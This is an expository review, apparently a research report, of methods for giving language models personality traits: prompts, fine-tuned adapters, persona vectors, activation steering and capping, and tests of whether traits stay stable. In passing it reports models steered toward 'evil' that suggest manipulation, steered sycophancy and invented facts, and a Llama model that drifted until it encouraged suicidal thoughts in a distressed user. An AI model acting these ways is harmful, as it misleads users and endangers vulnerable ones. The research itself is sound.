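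When traits are combined, their effects on behaviour may not add up even if the trait scores do. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), from the same wiki, describes an attempt to extend the approach to about ten times as many traits and reports that the behavioural effects of mixtures did not add up. The draft is unreviewed, but the finding is consistent with the unpredictable side effects in Llama. Someone who wants a model that is both anxious and conscientious would have to test how much the combination hedges rather than infer it from separate experiments on each trait.

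### Setting intermediate levels

The developer of a medical chatbot would probably want slightly more caution than usual, not an extreme level. The large gaps between assigned and measured scores showed that prompts are poor at making such small adjustments. Training offers finer control, although the best results come from systems trained on questionnaires.

In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) control how strongly a model shows a trait by using the fact that it acquires the trait gradually. While fine-tuning Qwen3 14B, they saved the adapter after every update and gave the model a personality questionnaire. A model that scored 30 points for extraversion and 10 for introversion, for example, counted as 75% extraverted. From the stable adapters, they picked a set spread evenly over the range of percentages. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to blend these adapters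 to reach a requested percentage.

Blended adapters missed the target by 6.8 percentage points on average. Using the saved adapter closest to the target missed by 10.2 points, and scaling a single trait direction, as in *Personality Vector*, missed by 11.4. Two prompting methods missed by 23.3 and 24.5 points on the same model, and by 22.4 and 15.0 points on GPT-5-mini.

The comparison gives the trained network an advantage, because Chen and Pan used the same 50-item questionnaires to reward it and to evaluate it. They also used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people by four pairs of opposites such as extraversion and introversion. None of the four corresponds to neuroticism, so the result doesn't show whether a model can be made moderately anxious with the same precision.

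Other systems accept trait scores as an input. *PsychAdapter* (2024) adds small components to a language model that adjust its text to match given Big Five scores, a link they learn from social media and blog posts. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) turns five scores from 0 to 100 into 64 "soft prompt" vectors, which take the place of words at the start of the input but need not correspond to actual words. A small network learns to produce the vectors from about 46,000 examples, roughly 30,000 from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 from Reddit users with known trait scores. Training also includes questionnaires. For a neuroticism target of 80, for example, the training program calculates which answer would yield that score and trains the system to give it.

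The vectors made conversation less natural, so a further stage uses DPO to correct this. The system generates five candidate replies for each situation, and a language model judges how natural they are and which traits they express. Each candidate's score is its naturalness minus a penalty for missing the target traits, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates become the chosen and rejected answers. Doubling the penalty made the traits easier to recognise but reduced naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5 out of 100.

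Cho and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B, using two questionnaires it had not been trained on. Typical errors were 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for a numerical trait prompt and 28.9 for always choosing the middle answer. The system's advantage was smaller in conversations. Human raters read dialogues between two simulated people and picked the person who showed more of a given trait. They were right 78.7% of the time with the trained system and 73.3% with the trait prompt (guessing would give 50%), but they found the prompted dialogues more natural.

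The gap between the two kinds of test exists because different Big Five questionnaires contain similar statements, so practice on some of them helps with the rest. The practice also helped outside questionnaires. Without it, language-model judges could identify the person with more of the trait only 51.3% of the time, down from 75.3%. Training a model to describe itself as anxious can therefore make its conversation more anxious, at least in this system. The study doesn't address whether it also makes the model less sure of its facts.

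### What a neutral adapter reveals

Some of the best evidence that a trained trait affects more than how a model describes itself comes from a test of frustration. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B produces increasingly desperate text as it repeatedly fails to solve a problem. Baines and colleagues repeated the test with impossible puzzles over eight turns and had a language model rate the frustration in each reply. One reply included the words "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". The adapter that amplifies neuroticism increased such outbursts, and the one that suppresses it reduced them. Inverting each adapter roughly reversed its effect.

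This is stronger evidence than a trait prompt can provide, because the model could not have been following an instruction to be anxious. General damage to the model is also unlikely to explain the frustration, because N and −N had opposite effects, and reversing such damage would probably not make the model calmer. The test shows that the trait carries over to a new situation, but frustration is so close to the definition of neuroticism that this behaviour is to be expected.

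Baines and colleagues also made a neutral adapter, using the same procedure but a definition that specified no variation on any of the five traits. It should have changed little, but it altered the amount of frustration in Gemma. It also altered how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Most of the change in Llama's apologies under the high-agreeableness adapter therefore looks like a product of the training procedure rather than of agreeableness.

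Baines and colleagues suggest that an instruction not to vary on any trait may itself produce an unusual manner, or that some other part of the procedure may be responsible. They found that one direction in the weights separated the original model from all ten trait adapters, which is consistent with a shared side effect of training. But when they shifted the adapters along that direction to improve them, the traits disappeared as well. The *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* attributes part of the shared change to self-reflection, which turned advice to the user into first-person speech in character. A model that talks more about itself could easily apologise more, whatever its trait.

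Even a neutral adapter may not be enough of a control. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer of a paper on personas in weight space asks for another comparison, with the weight change from fine-tuning on general instruction data, which doesn't define a character. If a model fine-tuned this way apologised as often as the neutral adapter, the cause would probably be fine-tuning in general; if not, it might be the character training.

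The same logic applies to stated confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model rates its confidence in its answers at 90% on average, at 79% with a neutral adapter, and at 75% with a neuroticism adapter. Only 4 points of the 15-point drop would be due to the trait. *FATE-5* offers another way to hold training constant, since one trained system covers all trait levels and a researcher can compare neuroticism targets of 20 and 80 directly.

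Neither comparison controls for hedges that the model copied from its training examples. *Persona Cartography* defines low conscientiousness partly as being "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting", so a teacher following that definition would probably write doubtful answers. The neutral adapter was not trained on such answers, so comparing against it cannot reveal the problem. Rewriting the training pairs so that the worried and calm answers express equal certainty about the facts would address this. If the model still reported lower confidence on new questions, copied hedges would not be enough to explain it.

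## What happens when traits are set through internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it writes, without changing its weights. A researcher can turn it on for one answer and off for the next, and the prompt doesn't have to mention the trait. The method requires access to the model's internals, so researchers test it mostly on models with public weights. The models in the experiments below date from 2024 and 2025.

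### Why a trait might be a direction

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adjusts the list, and the final version determines which token is likely to come next.

Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat map, a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes that raises some numbers and lowers others. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea that concepts correspond to directions back to Word2vec, an early program that turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". If personality works similarly,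 one pattern of changes should make any answer more anxious, whether the question is about paracetamol or a late train.

### How to make and use a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction that stands for a trait. Lambert describes an automated recipe that starts from the trait's name and a short description:

1. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that asks for the trait and one that suppresses it.
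2. The model under study answers the same questions with both kinds of instruction, and researchers record its activations at a chosen layer, averaged over each answer.
3. They average the activations of all the answers with the trait, do the same for the answers without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector, v.
4. They repeat this at other layers and keep the vector that steers most strongly.

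To steer the model, a program then removes the instructions and changes the activations h at that layer each time the model writes a token:

> new h = h + α × v

The strength α is positive to amplify the trait and negative to suppress it.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two anxious answers have average activations of (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two calm ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The group averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference between them, v, is (3, 4). If a token in an ordinary answer has activations of (3, 2), steering at α = 1 changes them to (6, 6), and steering at α = −1 changes them to (0, −2).

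The vector v can also be used to measure a trait, by calculating how far an answer's activations lie along its direction. To get this distance, called the projection, each activation is multiplied by the matching number in v, and the sum of the results is divided by the length of v (here 5). The projection is 7.8 for the average anxious answer and 2.8 for the average calm one. It is 3.4 for the ordinary answer, so that answer is fairly calm.

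### The original experiments

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They studied "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts) rather than the Big Five. In Lambert's account of the paper, stronger steering made the trait more pronounced. A model steered toward evil gave slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggested manipulation at 1.5, and produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Sycophancy ranged from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, and hallucination from small inaccuracies to made-up scientific findings. Lambert adds that the upper limit is unclear, and that in some research very strong steering weakened the effect.

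The paper also used the vectors to detect unwanted traits. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly a trait will appear in the answer, so a developer can flag a problem before the model responds. During fine-tuning, developers can compare the projection of each training example with that of the original model. Examples with a large gap are likely to shift the model's personality, even if an ordinary content filter would not flag them.

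Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the examples. Developers could do this when they fine-tune a chatbot on customer-service dialogues that contain useful information but also a lot of flattery.

### Detecting and steering the Big Five

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B's activations that follow each Big Five trait along its whole scale rather than just separate its two extremes. They had the model answer a 50-statement questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Hamlet, and briefly explain every answer. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a character description. The researchers then put these descriptions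 into prompts, asked the model ten ordinary questions such as "What are the primary colors?", and recorded its activations.

Each direction came from linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the trait score. The result can differ from a persona vector. In the two-number example, the activations add up to 11 in both anxious answers and to 4 in both calm ones, so regression would give the direction (1, 1), whereas the persona vector, which is the difference between the averages, is (3, 4). These two directions are close, but in thousands of dimensions they can be much further apart.

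When a prompt told the model to answer in keeping with an adjective such as "talkative", the directions cleanly separated adjectives from opposite ends of each trait, especially in the middle and later layers. But the adjective was in the prompt, so the separation may reflect only the adjectives' meanings.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and told it to pick the five that suited it best. With the most reliable version of the direction, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as α rose from −0.4 to 0.4. Beyond that range, the model wrote gibberish. When they added a description of an extravert to the prompt, steering had no effect. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, though the researchers only read these answers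 and did not score them.

### Adding and subtracting traits

A much more optimistic account comes from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They used the persona vector recipe to make ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. GPT-4.1-mini then scored how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100, in open-ended answers to questions they had not used to make the vectors. A selection of the scores for Qwen2.5 7B shows how unevenly the vectors worked:

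| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The default model was already so calm and dependable that these vectors changed it very little. It was also hard to make self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Steering toward nervousness had a strong effect, whereas older models had trouble with prompts for neuroticism.

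Combining vectors worked well in the reported tests. The "inventive" vector alone gave an inventiveness score of 88.4, and the "nervous" vector alone gave a nervousness score of 45.6. Combined, they gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8. Subtracting the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one kept the model extraverted but made it less agreeable.

However, the vectors were less independent than the paper suggests. It describes them as approximately orthogonal, or roughly at right angles, so that steering along one doesn't change the others. Their cosine similarity, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, was 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and 0.60 for nervous and careless. Steering toward nervousness at a strength of 2 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. If this carelessness also lowers accuracy, it complicates any study of confidence,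 as it does with fine-tuned models.

There is little evidence on how much steering a model with a vector reduces its accuracy. Lambert gives no figures for *Persona Vectors*. Feng and colleagues found almost no loss on a test of general knowledge (from 71% to 70% for Qwen2.5 7B), but they used a version of their system that sets steering strengths automatically, and it set them near zero for these questions. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a model steered strongly toward nervousness.

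One of their safety tests comes closer to measuring caution. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. The share fell to 21.1% with the "nervous" vector and rose to 29.1% with the "careless" one. These changes are modest and reported without margins of error. Because the set contains only harmful requests, the nervous model may have become better at recognising danger, or it may have refused more requests of all kinds. Distinguishing the two would require testing harmless requests as well, to measure over-refusal.

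### Steering choices between two actions

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose between two reasonable actions, which avoids scoring style. In one scenario, six bags of groceries are on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model either leaves them there or sorts everything. The 3,200 scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, yielding to pressure and several kinds of risk-taking. The model may be deciding for itself, advising a user or carrying out a task.

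The researchers used a separate set of scenarios to make a direction, called a Behavioral Mode Axis, for each pattern. They then used these axes to steer seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the target action 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% with steering toward it and 9.6% with steering away from it. Only about 0.1% of the steered answers were unreadable. Axes made from first-person decisions also worked in the other settings, though somewhat less well in tasks, where the gap between the two steered rates shrank from 79.6 to 67.4 percentage points.

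None of the 20 patterns is neuroticism. The closest is acting rashly when upset, which is only one part of neuroticism. The results make it plausible that steering toward anxiety would change a model's advice as well as its tone, but they include no test of this.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is mainly about open-ended text, since both studies that used forced choices found clear effects.

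| Study | Models | Where the vector is added | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Last token of the prompt, all layers | Picking statements; open-ended answers | Counting choices; reading the answers |
| Feng and colleagues | Several, 3B to 14B | One layer, while the model writes | Open-ended answers and dialogues | Language models, partly checked by people |
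| Liu and colleagues | Seven, 2B to 70B | One layer, throughout prompt and answer | Choosing between two actions | A program that reads the chosen letter |

The tasks explain part of this. A question about the primary colours leaves little room for personality, while Feng and colleagues asked questions designed to bring out the trait. Scoring matters too, because a reader without a scale can miss a moderate shift, though they should notice a rise in nervousness from 13 to 97. Human ratings also support GPT-4.1-mini's scores. Three experts rated 200 answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the model's.

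Differences in steering method are probably a larger part of the explanation. Frising and Balcells shifted the activations once, just before the answer began, so the effect could fade as the model wrote. The other two teams kept shifting them throughout the answer. They also built their directions from deliberately opposite examples, while Frising and Balcells's regression used characters who differed in many ways at once. Model size is a less likely cause, since Liu and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama about as well as an 8-billion-parameter one. Testing both kinds of direction on one model, with the same questions and timing, would settle the question.

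A description in the prompt doesn't always cancel steering. Feng and colleagues gave models a role, such as an overworked food-truck owner, and adjusted the steering at each turn of the conversation. A language-model judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. These prompts described a job and a situation rather than a fixed level of extraversion, which may have allowed steering to have more effect.

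### What a direction carries

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes its answers anxious, that direction has a causal effect on what the model writes. A detector alone cannot show this. Activations might, for example, move along the direction whenever the subject is stressful, and so predict anxious answers without causing them. The choice of vector also matters, since steering did not work reliably when Frising and Balcells used the directions along which activations varied most.

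But a vector contains everything that differed between the two groups of answers. Liu and colleagues showed this by making two axes for each pattern, one from the text of the contrasting answers and one from written reasons for choosing each action. In the grocery scenario, both axes led Llama 3.1 8B to leave the bags unsorted. Its response with the reasons axis described this as feeling "more spontaneous and flexible", while its response with the answers axis was that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack. The answers axis had included indifference along with a dislike of order. Across all 20 patterns, the two kinds of axis had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

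Liu and colleagues conclude that axes made from reasons are cleaner. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is the steered model's explanation of its choice, which may not reflect what led to the choice. Also, a different language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the reasons used to make the axes, so they are not a record of the steered model's own reasoning.

A vector for nervousness, like fine-tuning, could capture a habit of hedging from its example answers without any caution about the facts. Suppose the first number in the two-number example controls worried wording and the second controls how readily the model recommends checking the label, so the vector (3, 4) raises both. A researcher could estimate the direction for wording alone by comparing answers that give the same advice in a worried and a plain tone. Removing that direction from the vector would leave (0, 4). If the model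 still recommended checking the label more often, the original vector must have affected more than wording. Stated confidence would need its own test because it may depend on separate circuits in the model.

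## Repeated tests and long conversations as evidence of stability

Developers who give a chatbot a trait usually want it to last. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they use the word "stable" for four different things:

- The model gives the same answers when researchers repeat an identical test.
- Its score stays the same when they reword or reorder the statements.
- It shows the trait as strongly late in a long conversation as at the start.
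- It shows the same trait in another language.

A chatbot can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might describe itself as careful every time it takes a questionnaire but, twenty messages into a conversation, stop advising the user to ask a pharmacist.

### Repeating the same test

In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sophie Körner and other psychologists at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gave personality questionnaires in German to 70 people and seven chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 3, Gemma, Phi-3 and Orca 2). They tested each chatbot ten times and found fairly constant profiles, according to Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?*, a Romanian news report. When they repeated the test a day later, the Big Five scores correlated at 0.88 with the earlier ones. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* reports this figure and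 says the researchers consider it comparable to results for people. However, Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes the retest as covering only one chatbot, so the figure may not apply to all seven.

A retest is also weaker evidence of stability for a model than for a person. People may change between two tests, but a model's weights stay the same unless its developer updates them. The program running the model usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Repeating a test therefore mainly measures how much this randomness affects the answers.

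A model's personality scores usually vary little when it repeats the same test. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, researchers gave three OpenAI models the Big Five Inventory 20 times each. GPT-5's neuroticism score averaged 2.11 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and GPT-4o's averaged 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning altered the spread of scores but hardly affected the averages.

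Models also express assigned traits consistently across repeated tests. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They ran each of three prompt versions 50 times. The assigned level accounted for 92% of the variation in self-report scores. This figure is so high partly because the levels were far apart, with average scores of 1.2 for low and 29.0 for high on a scale of 0 to 36.

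Scores varied most at moderate levels, but much of that variation came from differences between models. With moderate prompts, Claude averaged 15.7 and GPT OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, averaged 22.1. Claude's scores varied by less than a point. A developer who finds a prompt that makes one model moderately cautious can probably rely on it from one conversation to the next, but would need to test it again before using it with another model.

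Other studies found less stability. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later version that includes GPT-4o, reports tests on two occasions. GPT-4 and Gemini were inconsistent on most of the questionnaires, while Llama 3 and GPT-4o were the most consistent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also reports that scores varied widely between repeated tests.

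The choice of statistic could explain some of the disagreement, because it can make the same small fluctuations look stable or unstable. Suppose ten runs of one chatbot all score between 2.0 and 2.2 on neuroticism, and ten more runs the next day do the same. The average has hardly moved, but the correlation between the two days may be close to zero, because chance determines which runs score 2.2. If a researcher instead uses the scores of several chatbots that differ widely, the correlation between the two days will be high.

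### Changing the wording and the order

The largest study of rewording and reordering is *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. They used the 44-statement Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on three darker traits, including narcissism. Most of their comparisons cover 23 models with public weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Only four of these models have more than 50 billion parameters.

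To test the effect of order, they put the statements in 250 random sequences and set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the usual randomness from a model's answers. They presented the statements one at a time and left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. A model that has just agreed that it worries a lot may be more likely to agree that it gets nervous easily. Serapio-García and colleagues used separate prompts to avoid this.

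The answers became steadier as models grew larger, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine sequences out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. Trait scores can vary less because they average several answers. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer, the average of the inventory's eight neuroticism statements would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 if the answers varied independently, and 0.3 if they rose and fell together. Either amount is small compared with the shifts of 3 points or more that trait prompts produced in the largest models, but it could easily hide a subtle change, such as the effect of making a chatbot slightly more cautious.

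For the rewording test, Tosato and colleagues had a Qwen model write 100 versions of each statement, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. Rewording caused more variation than reordering alone in the four largest models, but the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller ones. The researchers also replaced statements that make little sense for a chatbot, such as "Is depressed, blue", which became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so ill-fitting statements can't be the main cause of the variation.

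Contrary to common expectations, models generally gave more varied answers when they reasoned first. The experiment, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and so reaches different answers. Reasoning also usually made the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models assign a higher probability to the answer they gave. Once a model has written an argument for "4", it is nearly certain to write "4", even if the next run would lead it to "2". Studies of confidence therefore need to allow for the possibility that a model is almost certain of an answer it would not repeat.

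The other surprise was that leaving the earlier questions and answers in view made the four largest models more consistent and the smaller ones much less so. Capable models may use their earlier answers to keep their self-description coherent, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The conversation history contained only other questionnaire items and the model's answers, so the result is only weak evidence of how stable a trait is in ordinary conversation.

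Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour and warn against relying on them in medicine and law. This goes well beyond their data, which they acknowledge come entirely from questionnaires. A model that rates "worries a lot" as 2 in one sequence and 3 in another may still give the same advice about paracetamol every time.

### How traits change during a conversation

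In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their simulated people talk for 18 turns with another model, which asked simple questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated person filled in the ADHD questionnaire, and three language models rated the symptoms visible in everything it had written so far.

| Assigned level | Change in self-report, turn 6 to 18 | Change in raters' score, turn 6 to 18 |
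|---|---|---|
| High | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The models kept describing themselves as the prompt required, but their writing matched the prompt less and less. When the prompt set the high level, the raters' score fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real decline may have been larger, because the text the raters judged at turn 18 still included the early turns. The raters also agreed with one another less as the conversation went on, so the later scores are less certain.

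Self-reports can drift as well. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 separate runs gave the same score. Yet in four of five models, scores rose over nine neutral exchanges. The simulated patients described themselves as more ill by the end, so drift doesn't always weaken the assigned character.

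Baines and colleagues compared three methods for keeping openness low in Llama 3.1 8B over a 15-turn conversation: a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one of their trained adapters, and activation capping.

Activation capping is a form of steering that acts only when the activations go past a set limit. Lu and colleagues introduced it to keep models from drifting too far from the default Assistant. The program calculates the projection p of the activations h along a direction and compares it with the limit c. To hold a trait down, it applies this rule at each token:

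> if p > c, new h = h − (p − c) × u; otherwise h stays the same

Here u is the direction scaled to a length of 1. In the earlier example with two activations per token, the direction for anxiety was (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The average anxious answer, at (5, 6), had a projection of 7.8. With a limit of 5, capping lowers that projection to 5 by moving the answer to about (3.3, 3.8). The ordinary token at (3, 2) has a projection of 3.4, which is below the limit, so capping doesn't change it. Ordinary steering at a strength of −1 would change both. To keep a model close to the Assistant, the program instead raises any projection that falls below a minimum.

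In the 15-turn test, the system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score later returned to the level of the unaltered model. The adapter and the cap kept openness down throughout, and the text was slightly more coherent with the adapter. The system prompt's effect probably faded because the prompt is a short passage at the start of a growing conversation, while an adapter or a cap acts on every new token.

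The evidence is limited. Baines and colleagues made two runs of ten conversations for each method, all with one small model, and openness varied a lot even in the unaltered model. They also didn't adjust the three methods to the same initial strength, so the scores don't show which method is strongest. This matters less for the fading seen with the system prompt, because that is a change over time within the same conversations. The test covered only openness, and neuroticism might behave differently.

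Both the length and the subject of a conversation affect drift. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant during coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks, but reliably moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Lambert describes a conversation with a simulated user in distress in which Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced the problem. Many people who ask a medical chatbot about a possible overdose will be frightened, so a test with a calm, neutral user may overestimate how long the chatbot stays cautious.

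### Changing the language

Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the Big Five Inventory-2 to five chatbots, according to Digital Trends. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat in French as well, running the test 30 times in each language. In the results, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, the chatbots generally described themselves as cooperative and dependable, with little negative emotion, whatever the language.

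The differences between languages were measurable, but those in the published examples are tiny. GPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for openness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81. Gemini's shift is more relevant to caution because its self-ratings in Mandarin were higher for conscientiousness and lower for proneness to negative emotion. The researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effects of the training data or the translation of the statements.

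In an earlier study, researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) gave GPT-4o a different personality questionnaire in six languages, including Hebrew, Turkish and Spanish, and its answers also varied significantly. They used Google Translate, which could have altered the statements. To look for a cause other than translation, they also asked GPT-4o to answer in English as a native speaker from each of five countries. Its answers matched national stereotypes, according to UOC's *A study has shown that ChatGPT displays different "personalities"*. This shows that cultural associations can change the scores without any translation, but naming a country in the prompt is a much stronger cue than writing in another language.

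Anthropic, which develops Claude, has studied real conversations instead of questionnaires. It found that Claude behaves differently depending on the language and the model version, Digital Trends reports, but the company doesn't yet know whether this is a flaw or a reasonable adaptation to different cultures. Digital Trends treats the Anthropic and *Royal Society Open Science* studies as supporting each other, but that support is limited because the first measured how Claude acts and the second how different chatbots describe themselves. Neither questionnaire study assigned the chatbots a trait, so it is still unclear whether a prompt for high neuroticism in English would have the same effect on answers in Mandarin.

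### Which stability steady hedging needs

A model can be stable under fixed conditions and change when the conditions do, so repeating a test in one setting may not show how stable the model is in others. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), five repeated tests in a neutral setting gave nearly identical scores, but adding a location or a life event to the prompt shifted them. The shifts were limited in plain language models and much larger in AutoGen, a system that coordinates several model-based agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

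Repeating a questionnaire is the least useful check for a user who wants a model to hedge consistently. Han and colleagues found that self-report scores poorly predict what models do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) found the same in 25 models, even with a questionnaire designed around things language models do.

Users need a chatbot's caution to stay consistent throughout a long conversation, including when they reword a question or switch languages. If a user asks about taking paracetamol with a cold remedy in their third message and again, worded differently, in their thirtieth, the chatbot should express about the same doubt and give the same warning, unless it has learned something relevant in between.

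A chatbot can hedge steadily while hedging some answers more than others. A developer could test for steadiness by asking a fixed set of medicine questions at the start of a conversation, then asking reworded versions after a long exchange with a worried user. The developer should compare the answers question by question, because the total number of warnings can stay the same while the advice becomes less safe. This would happen if the chatbot dropped its warning about paracetamol and added one about a harmless throat lozenge.

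## Task experiments on how set traits change behaviour

Researchers test whether a trait changes a model's behaviour as well as its self-description by giving it tasks that allow more than one choice and comparing its choices with and without the trait. The results seem contradictory. One study found that trait prompts changed questionnaire answers but hardly changed choices, while others found large effects on accuracy, moral judgment and agreement with users.

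### Self-reports as predictors of behaviour

Han and colleagues gave questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (control over impulses in pursuit of a goal) to twelve post-trained models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, and moral dilemmas presented with a user's contrary opinion measured sycophancy. In a test of stereotyping, the models matched terms for two social groups, such as typically white and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad". In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions, half of which contained invented names, and rated their confidence when answering and again on review. The honesty test gave separate scores for how well confidence matched accuracy and how well the two ratings agreed.

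Research on people suggests the direction in which each trait should affect each measure. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Across all links, significant or not, the share in the expected direction was highest for agreeableness (62%) and lowest for neuroticism (45%). Neuroticism was related to calibration in the expected direction, but few of those results were significant.

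The largest models did somewhat better. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in humans was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly better than chance, and with twelve models tested, one such result could be luck.

The researchers then used prompts to set traits. Some prompts described an agreeable character, which should increase sycophancy, and others described one with strong self-regulation, which should reduce risk-taking. They wrote each kind in three styles from earlier research, then measured how well each score predicted whether the model had received a trait prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable prompt was present by roughly 40 to 80, depending on the style. The same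 rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking scores did not reliably predict whether the self-regulation prompt was present.

The prompts had a very large effect on how the models described themselves but little or none on their choices, although at least one style of agreeable prompt had a small but statistically significant effect on sycophancy. The choice of tasks made a negative result more likely, because Han and colleagues picked the two that had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the first part of the study. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so a model that gives way to the user makes no mistake. An agreeable model might respond differently to a user who is wrong about a fact, such as the safe dose of paracetamol.

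None of the twelve models is current in 2026, but newer models also describe themselves more favourably than their behaviour justifies. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites such as "cruel" and "kind". They conclude that the models' tendency to invent facts undermines their claim to be precise, and that their sycophancy complicates their claim to be kind. The models described themselves as they are by default, so the study doesn't show how setting a trait changes behaviour.

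### Trait prompts and test scores

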